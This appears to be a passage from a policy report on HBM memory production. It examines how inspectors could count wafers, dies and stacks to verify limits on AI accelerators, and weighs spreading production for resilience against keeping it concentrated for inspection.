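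Final packaging would be an equally good place to count, because every accelerator that uses HBM goes through it. The two counts would be most useful together. Different companies, mostly in different countries, hold the two sets of records, so a false entry in one should not match the other.

### From wafers to accelerators

If inspectors trust the makers' shipment records, the calculation is a single division: the number of stacks shipped, divided by the number in each accelerator. To check those records, they can start from the wafers:

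A = W × d × y ÷ (s × h)

Here A is the number of accelerators, W the number of wafers, d the number of dies per wafer, y the share of dies that end up in working stacks, s the number of stacks per accelerator, and h the number of memory dies per stack.

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 HBM wafers a month, each with 500 dies, and its customers build accelerators with eight stacks of twelve dies. These numbers are assumptions, but 500 dies per wafer is realistic because a 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 584 dies of 121 square millimetres before losses at the round edge and from sawing. A 60 percent yield is also plausible. If 68 percent of the dies work and 89 percent of the stacks survive assembly, about 60 percent of the dies end up in working stacks.

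| Monthly result | Yield of 60% | Yield of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Dies in working stacks | 3,000,000 | 2,250,000 |
| Working stacks | 250,000 | 187,500 |
| Accelerators | 31,250 | about 23,400 |
| Dies scrapped | 2,000,000 | 2,750,000 |

An inspector who doesn't know the yield could assume that every die works, which gives a maximum of about 52,100 accelerators a month.

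The calculation gives an upper limit because some stacks are lost in final packaging and others sit in storage. Stacks from earlier months can also raise this month's output, so inspectors need an opening inventory as well as a count of new production. If designers and packaging companies already had 100,000 stacks, the limit at 60 percent yield would be (250,000 + 100,000) ÷ 8, or 43,750 accelerators.

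The limit also depends on which accelerator the memory goes into. At 3 gigabytes per die, the fab's monthly output is 9 million gigabytes, which is enough for 31,250 of Nvidia's B300s or nearly 64,000 of its older H200s. Reporting the gigabytes and converting them to accelerator counts afterwards is safer.

Gigabytes can also be compared directly with some proposed limits on AI hardware. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes a draft treaty that would require registration of any group of accelerators with at least 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. Developers can split a training run among many small sites, but in the usual method each site has to hold a complete copy of the model. Limiting each site's memory is therefore a way to limit the size of the model.

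Confusing dies with stacks can make the estimate badly wrong. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) forecast that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70 percent of the packages worked. That arithmetic is right only if "dies" means stacks (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 = 612,500). If it means single dies, and each stack contains eight, they would be enough for only about 77,000 accelerators.

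### Epoch AI's estimate from sales

Without access to the makers' records, Epoch AI works in the opposite direction, from accelerators sold to memory used. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates sales of each chip from company revenue and average prices. It then calculates the value of the HBM inside them:

HBM used, in dollars = accelerators × gigabytes in each × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

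For example, if HBM cost $12 a gigabyte and 95 percent of packages worked, making 100,000 B300s would use 100,000 × 288 × $12 ÷ 0.95, or about $364 million of HBM. Dividing by 0.95 accounts for good memory lost in failed packages.

To estimate when the memory was used, Epoch AI assumes that HBM enters the packaging line about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the memory to the quarter before the sale and one-third to the quarter of the sale.

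Sales figures leave out accelerators that a company has made but not sold, so Epoch AI counts these using company accounts and news reports. When the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 accelerator in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that amount by the estimated cost of making each H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports.

Epoch AI estimates the total supply of HBM by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by its market share. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the quarter that ended in August 2025. At a 21 percent share, this implies a world market of about $9.5 billion, the same as Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about $35 billion, in line with Micron's estimate of the market. Epoch AI has more confidence in the yearly totals than in the quarterly ones, because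 the makers don't consistently report HBM revenue separately and analysts disagree about market shares.

Converting dollars into accelerators adds more uncertainty because the result depends on the price of memory. Epoch AI estimates the HBM market at $11.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. That would buy enough memory for 3.2 million B300s at $12 a gigabyte, but only 2.6 million at $15. At the lower price, the fab in the example would supply about 3 percent of the world's HBM.

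These estimates are good enough for many policy questions. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using them to check whether exporting H200s to China would leave less capacity for American customers, because the export licences require that it not do so. But the estimates are much too rough to verify a treaty. The tenth of the 2025 market that the four American designers did not use was worth about $3.5 billion, enough to buy the memory for a million B300s at $12 a gigabyte. Some of that memory went to smaller designers, and some of the difference may be error. An inspector would need the makers' own records to tell how much was error.

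### What an inspector would have to see

| Record | Who holds it | What an inspector could learn | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts, by product | Memory maker | The largest number of dies that could exist | Customers could see how much HBM is coming and bargain harder |
| Yields and scrap | Memory maker | How many dies should have reached working stacks | Rivals could work out costs and technical problems |
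| Stack serial numbers | Memory maker and packaging company | Whether each stack went into a known accelerator | The numbers could reveal output by plant and date |
| Deliveries | Memory maker, packaging company and accelerator designer | Who received the stacks, and when | Orders reveal a designer's plans months before a launch |

Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial information among the main risks of governing AI through hardware. A memory maker would worry most about its yields, because a rival could use them to estimate the maker's costs and set its own prices accordingly. An inspectorate could publish only the combined output of all three makers, though its staff would still see the details. Even then, each maker could subtract its own output from the total and learn the combined output of the other two.

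Delivery records are the easiest to check because the buyer has a matching set. Every stack that a packaging company receives should later be in a finished accelerator, in storage or scrapped. US export rules already require a limited version of this check for some HBM sent to packaging plants in China, and an investigation if more than 1 percent is missing.

That tolerance would be too loose for a strict treaty. One percent of 250,000 stacks is 2,500 stacks, or 90,000 gigabytes at 36 gigabytes each. That much memory from a fab with about 3 percent of world output could equip about 70 groups of accelerators every month, each at the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

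Giving each stack a serial number would allow a more exact check than comparing totals. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove the memory later. An inspector counting packages would have recorded accelerators that were useless for AI and missed the real ones the buyers built from the same stacks. With serial numbers, an inspector who later found one of those stacks in a different accelerator could trace it to the company that received it.

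#### Checking a false yield

A maker could hide production by understating its yield. If the fab in the example reported a yield of 45 percent but achieved 60 percent, it could divert 62,500 stacks a month, enough for about 94,000 accelerators a year.

Counting scrapped dies would reveal an understated yield. If the yield were really 45 percent, the fab would have 2.75 million scrapped dies a month, but it would have only 2 million. Inspectors would also have to test a sample of the scrap, because the maker could make up the difference with faulty dies from ordinary DRAM. They could also count base dies, since every stack needs one. For SK hynix's HBM4, TSMC has its own record of how many base dies it supplied.

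A falsely reported yield would be hardest to recognise at a new plant. Early yields are often low and change quickly, so inspectors would have no history to compare them with. They could station more people there while production increases and count stacks directly as they leave the test machines.

### What the count would miss

#### Hardware and memory that already exist

A count that begins today leaves out the accelerators companies have already bought. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company and attributed another 1.12 million to China in general. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The fab in the example would need about nine years to supply memory for that many new accelerators.

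Finding these chips requires other methods. Parshall calculates that sixteen H100s running day and night, with cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. An electricity company could easily notice this load if the chips had their own meter. If the owner hid them behind a large factory's meter, inspectors would have to visit possible sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need about as many visits as the roughly 30,000 workplace-safety inspections the United States carries out each year.

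Old stocks of memory, such as Huawei's reported 13 million stacks, would also be missing from a count of new production.

#### Accelerators without HBM from the three makers

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, using Chinese HBM, stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM and slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, the figure would be around 1 percent. Counting only new Chinese HBM could therefore miss up to three-quarters of Huawei's output, and counting only at the three large HBM makers could miss nearly all of it.

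Counting memory also gives a useful upper limit on accelerator production only while memory is the scarcest part. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow through 2030, to the point where weaker processors limit Huawei more than memory does. China could then have far more HBM than it could use, and an estimate based on memory would greatly overstate how many accelerators it makes.

#### Secret production

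Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret fabs for advanced AI chips infeasible for now, because the fabs are so large and complex. The same reasoning should apply to DRAM fabs. A secret stacking plant would be easier to build, but it would still need DRAM wafers.

The more realistic danger is secret HBM production inside a known fab. Suppose a fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, declares 10,000 of them as HBM, and secretly makes HBM on another 5,000. At the yields in the example, it could supply memory for about 15,600 extra accelerators a month. To detect this, inspectors would have to see the records for all DRAM made in the building. They could also monitor the machines that make HBM's vertical connections, which ordinary DRAM doesn't need.

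#### What people do with the chips

Parshall uses two terms from arms control, "completeness" to mean that inspectors have accounted for every chip and "correctness" to mean that owners are using the chips as they declared. Counting memory helps only with completeness, because even a perfect count wouldn't show whether an accelerator was being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model.

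Better software also lets the same number of chips do more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a group of accelerators that was too small to be dangerous could, two years later, do work that once needed a group nine times its size.

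### Proposals to inspect memory makers

At least two recent proposals include memory production in an inspection system. The more detailed one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the 1,280-gigabyte limit. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, published it in November 2025. Article VI lists HBM fabrication among the activities to monitor, along with making processors, testing, packaging and assembly. The treaty's notes call this list "a good start".

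The draft treaty would halt AI chip production at any plant where inspectors could not track it, and would allow a yearly limit on total production. It leaves monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet, so it doesn't specify which records a memory maker would hand over.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that monitoring is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies, including SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. They propose tracking every new AI chip from the fab to an approved data centre. Of the eight earlier proposals they compared, six included some tracking of chip production, but only three included fab inspections. None of this is a detailed plan for counting wafers and memory stacks.

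Other proposals cover chip factories in general. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting these factories to check that they make no more than an agreed number of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

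Stationing inspectors at factories has precedents. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Watching the gates would not work for HBM, because a month's output could leave in a few suitcases. International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards are a closer model, since the agency's inspectors check records, cameras and seals inside the plant.

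Counting memory at the plants could start sooner than most technical alternatives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Memory makers already keep records, but inspectors would still need legal access and time to learn how each plant works.

That access would depend on countries other than the United States and China, which would lead the draft treaty. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would have to let foreign inspectors examine the secrets of some of their most valuable companies, and every country that gained a memory plant would have to agree to the same.

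## Deciding how widely production should be spread

Spreading production across more sites and suppliers protects output but makes the supply chain harder to control and inspect. A government that gains an HBM plant can turn inspectors away, while countries without one stay dependent on South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. How much protecting output conflicts with keeping control depends on what a company or government adds. A second acid supplier and a new HBM maker in China would both spread the supply chain, but with very different effects.

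### The case for keeping the chain narrow

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they agreed they should. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty with the 1,280-gigabyte limit. He asks governments only to keep open the option of halting AI, not to halt it now.

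The argument for a narrow supply chain starts from the difference between training a model and running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a few are enough to run the finished model, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Governments would therefore have to act before a dangerous model exists. Barnett proposes gathering AI chips into monitored data centres, which works only if new chips can't go anywhere else. That means tracking production, which is feasible while so few companies make the chips and their memory.

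Barnett considers tracking production much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, but thinks that losing the ability to track it would be difficult to reverse. The paper calls the present concentration "a governance asset that should be actively preserved" and recommends export controls to keep chipmaking from spreading to more countries. At a minimum, it says, governments should let chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to comply with a future verification system.

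The minimum condition would still allow production to spread a good deal. It wouldn't obviously rule out a new fab in Ohio or a larger one in Hiroshima. But applying it requires forecasting how governments will behave over the decades a fab may operate. Barnett rates a state's refusal to accept inspection as reversible, and a government willing today could also later refuse. The paper concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections now, so it is hard to say which countries meet the condition.

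A government could rely less on forecasts by attaching conditions to its export licences. Before the machines arrived, the buyer would agree to keep records of its wafers and stacks, and the host government would agree to admit inspectors if a treaty came into force. The threat of withholding parts and servicing would give both a reason to comply.

Barnett describes the current cost of the recommended policies as relatively small. That claim is less convincing for memory, because most of the losses from a narrow supply chain come when something interrupts it, and the paper doesn't estimate those losses.

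### How long concentration might last

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, starts from the same concentration but expects it to erode, and warns that a system designed around it is "building on a foundation it cannot control". Governments can require chipmakers to build meters or off-switches into AI chips only while buyers have no other source. If production spreads before these tools are ready, buyers can choose chips without them, and the tools may be useless even if they work perfectly.

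It gives two scenarios, in which governments would lose this leverage around 2032 or around 2036. Built-in meters would take five and a half to eight years to come into wide use, so if work began at the start of 2027, they would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. At best, that is barely in time for the earlier date, but it is one to three and a half years ahead of the later one.

The two dates are rough scenarios that depend mainly on the spread of processor fabs and on new ways of training models across many sites. Memory production could spread on a different schedule. CXMT, the Chinese company closest to making HBM in volume, still has low yields, though a few years of good progress could raise them.

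Trying harder to preserve concentration might also end it sooner. The paper cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls push the rival country to develop its own technology, while very loose ones allow evasion.

This deadline matters less for counting memory at the plants than for built-in meters, because the makers already keep the records. Starting the count early would also help after production spread. Inspectors with a complete count of the HBM made up to 2032 would still know how much of it existed, though not how much the new plants were adding.

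### The case for spreading production

#### Disasters and wars

A war on the Korean peninsula could stop all of South Korea's HBM plants at once. At the rate Bernstein estimated for the third quarter of 2026, a three-month stoppage would remove about $16.3 billion of HBM from the market, and Micron has no spare capacity to replace it.

Someone who wants to slow AI might not see this as a loss, but supporters of control still have a reason to want some resilience. A severe interruption would also cut off most of the world's ordinary DRAM, and governments would probably respond by paying for their own fabs as fast as they could, with little thought for inspection. That could end the concentration that inspectors rely on.

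#### The power of a few companies and states

Moon (2026), in *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*, reports that customers had asked SK hynix for 60 to 100 percent more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026, but SK chairman Chey Tae-won expected no company to open meaningful new capacity in 2027. Speaking in July 2026, Chey described "near-chaotic lobbying" in which foreign governments were already intervening for their own industries. He said that "governments will start pressuring other governments soon" and expected Seoul to be a target.

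Chey also called memory prices "abnormal" and argued that, if they stayed high, they would attract new competitors and the kind of retaliation that other Asian exporters have faced. He had a reason to stress the danger, because he was making the case for building fabs faster. But a seller has little to gain from saying that its record prices must come down, so that part of the warning is more credible.

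Memory makers could keep their bargaining power even if they built fabs in more countries. If SK hynix built a fab in Ohio, its customers would still depend on SK hynix, but some bargaining power would shift from South Korea to the United States. Buyers would have another company to turn to only if a new maker entered the market or a smaller one grew faster.

#### Unequal access

High costs and export controls keep most countries out of chipmaking, and many also struggle to buy advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on a "Compute South" of countries less able to shape how AI develops and a "Compute Desert" of countries with almost no influence over it.

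Moving some production from South Korea to the United States or Japan would help these countries very little. They would gain more from a larger total supply, which would lower prices, or from a promised share of it. Barnett suggests renting out computing power over the internet instead of selling chips to many small buyers. This would widen access and keep the hardware in a few large data centres, but users could keep working only as long as a foreign company allowed it.

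### What 18 experts recommended

In *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) asked 18 specialists what should change in the chip supply chain. Nine came from industry, five from universities and four from government or non-profit organisations. They took part in a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025. Thirteen attended the first day and eleven the second, but only six attended both.

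On the first day, small groups listed problems along the supply chain, rated how likely and serious each was, and wrote recommendations. On the second day, they described the future they wanted and said who should bring it about. Four researchers then sorted the worksheets and notes into nine kinds of problem and eleven kinds of recommendation.

One group wrote that the global supply chain "is not robust against catastrophes" because a local shutdown can have worldwide effects. The recommendations included second suppliers within a country and across regions, and backup plans in case world trade broke up. But the participants rejected complete separation between countries as too damaging to the economy and the environment. They preferred to keep trading under agreements between chipmaking regions such as the European Union, Taiwan and South Korea.

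The workshop shows which ideas a mixed group of specialists found sensible, but it is weak evidence that those ideas work. Most participants came from Germany or elsewhere in Europe, and Sony and the German chipmaker Infineon helped organise the workshop. The exercise covered the whole chip industry, not memory alone. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals still need weighing against their costs. Inspection of AI hardware was not among the eleven kinds of recommendation, so the study can't be used to decide how to balance inspection against resilience.

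The participants' environmental objection holds when countries duplicate one another's factories and the extra ones stand partly idle, because this multiplies the use of water, energy and long-lasting chemicals. During a shortage, however, a fab in Ohio may replace one that SK hynix would otherwise have built in South Korea. Choosing Ohio then changes the environmental impact only by the difference between the two sites.

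### Five ways to spread the supply chain

HBM wafers and stacks now come from at most eight locations: five in South Korea, two in Taiwan and one in Japan. If all the announced sites open on schedule and supply HBM, there will be about 14 by the end of 2030. The new ones would be Yongin and Gwangju in South Korea; Boise, Clay and West Lafayette in the United States; and Singapore.

Fourteen locations is still a small number to inspect compared with the more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations where the International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards. Suppose inspectors have a 98 percent chance of getting each location's yearly count right. The chance that every count is right is 0.98⁸, or 85 percent, with eight locations and 0.98¹⁴, or 75 percent, with 14. Raising the accuracy at each location to 98.9 percent would restore the 85 percent chance. But if a single location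 refuses to admit inspectors, the world total is unknown, however accurate the other counts are.

Which governments host the plants therefore matters more than how many plants there are. The draft treaty would already need the consent of the United States and China as its leaders, and of South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as hosts, so a new plant in any of these would not add a party. The table compares five changes on this basis and splits the stockpile in two because materials and finished memory have different effects.

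| Change | Effect on resilience | Extra places to inspect | Extra governments that must accept inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second chemical supplier | Covers the loss of the first, unless they share a source | None | None |
| Larger stock of materials | Keeps a fab running for weeks or months | None | None |
| Larger stock of finished HBM | Keeps accelerator production going when a memory plant stops | Every warehouse | Any new country that holds a stock |
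| New stacking plant in Indiana | Covers the loss of Korean stacking lines while wafers keep arriving | One | None beyond the treaty's leaders |
| SK hynix wafer fab in Ohio | Keeps some wafers coming if South Korea stops | One | None beyond the treaty's leaders |
| New HBM maker in China | Helps Chinese buyers, and others only if they can buy from it | At least one | None on paper, but everything depends on China's consent |

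#### A second chemical supplier

A fab can add a second supplier of hydrofluoric acid without making its HBM harder to count, because inspectors would look at dies and stacks and would not need to visit the acid plant. The only government involved may be one that licenses the acid's export.

A second source of a chemical weakens any country that might use its supply as a threat. Japan had much less power over South Korea's supply of hydrogen fluoride after Korean companies learned to purify their own. But American controls on HBM rely on machines rather than chemicals, so a second source would not weaken them. For most chemicals, then, spreading production can make supply more resilient with little loss of control.

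#### A larger stockpile

The same is true of a larger stock of wafers, gases or spare parts, which only someone with a working fab can use. Finished HBM is different, because its owner needs only processors and a packaging line to turn it into accelerators. Three months' output from the fab in the earlier example, which makes 250,000 stacks a month, would be enough for 93,750 accelerators with eight stacks each.

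A stock held for emergencies can also defeat a later ban, as Huawei's purchases before December 2024 showed. Barnett warns that states may secretly stockpile AI hardware if they expect a worldwide prohibition. Outsiders would struggle to tell a genuine emergency reserve from such a stockpile, so the reserve's owner would need to declare it and let inspectors check it.

Memory makers could reduce this risk by storing finished dies unstacked. A thief or a government that seized the dies would still need a stacking plant to make HBM. The reserve would protect buyers if a wafer fab stopped, but not if the stacking lines did. It would also lose much of its value when the next generation of HBM arrived.

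#### A new stacking plant

권 reports that SK hynix's Indiana plant, which will stack dies from Korean wafers, should have a finished cleanroom in October 2028 and begin volume production in the third quarter of 2029.

The Indiana plant adds one more place to inspect, but it also gives inspectors a useful check. The Korean fab, customs officers and the plant will each record the wafers, so inspectors can compare three sets of records. Someone could still take wafers in transit, but they would have to stack the chips themselves to make advanced memory.

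Some South Koreans want their companies' expansion in America to stop at packaging. 권 quotes Kim Yong-seok, a professor at Gachon University, who says Samsung and SK hynix should respond to American pressure mainly by building packaging plants and keep investment in the most important wafer production in South Korea.

#### A second wafer site in an allied state

An SK hynix wafer fab in Ohio would do more for resilience. If it made a fifth of the company's HBM wafers, it would provide about 10 percent of the world's supply. If production in South Korea stopped completely, the rest of the world could make 28 percent of the usual amount of HBM instead of 18 percent. This assumes that the Indiana plant could stack all the Ohio dies and that TSMC kept supplying base dies from Taiwan.

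Inspectors would have one more fab to visit, and their job there would be harder until its yields settled. No new government would have to accept inspection, but South Korea might have to approve the fab. EconoTimes' *SK hynix Keeps Proposed Ohio DRAM Plant Decision Open as 2026 Ends* (2026) explains that some DRAM processes are "national core technologies", which a company can't use abroad without Seoul's permission. South Korea has a reason to hesitate, since it would lose some bargaining power to Washington if the fab were built.

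SK hynix had wanted to start construction in December 2026, but said in a filing on December 1 that it had made no final decision. *SK Hynix keeps US and Japan expansion options open* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company will judge foreign sites by business feasibility, infrastructure, the local chip industry and customers' needs. None of these criteria concerns inspection, so a government that wants a new fab to be easy to inspect would have to ask for that, and the best time is when it is offering a subsidy. It could require a serial number on every stack and standardized records of wafer starts, which would cost little in a plant that already tracks its own production.

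Export controls can also make it harder to spread production to an ally. *SK Hynix’s China plans pose test for US semiconductor investment goals* (Lee, 2026) describes a growing conflict between America's limits on chipmaking in China and its efforts to attract Korean investment. Two months later, that conflict derailed Solidigm's New York project. According to The Korea Times, the state governor's spokesperson called it "unfortunate" that the Trump administration "could not clear a path" for the investment.

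Barnett's minimum condition would probably have allowed the New York flash-memory fabs but raised doubts about sending more equipment to Dalian, the Chinese plant meant to help pay for them. If the money had come from elsewhere, Washington might have been able to restrict equipment exports to Dalian and still get the new fabs.

#### A new maker in a rival state

A successful Chinese HBM maker would be a fourth source of supply. If it took 10 percent of the market from the other three in proportion to their shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by company would fall from 3,836 to about 3,207 (3,836 × 0.9² + 10²), which is below the minimum possible with three companies.

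The lower score would exaggerate the benefit to other countries. An American accelerator designer gains no protection from a supplier whose memory it can't buy because of trade restrictions or because China keeps the output. Chinese designers would gain a great deal, since they could keep working during a foreign ban.

For the same reason, the United States would lose most of its power to limit Chinese accelerators by withholding HBM. Counting would also become harder. Inspectors who lost track of memory could normally check final packaging instead, where Akimitsu puts TSMC's share at about 90 percent, but a Chinese supply chain with its own memory, processors and packaging would bypass that check too.

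Resilience and control conflict most sharply in this case. Other governments can slow a Chinese maker by withholding equipment, but they can't stop China from trying. If China accepted inspection, its plants would be little harder to count than South Korea's. Without inspectors, outsiders could see a large DRAM fab by satellite but couldn't tell what it was making. A fab that started 100,000 wafers a month might be supplying memory for no accelerators or, at the yields in the earlier example, for more than 300,000 a month.
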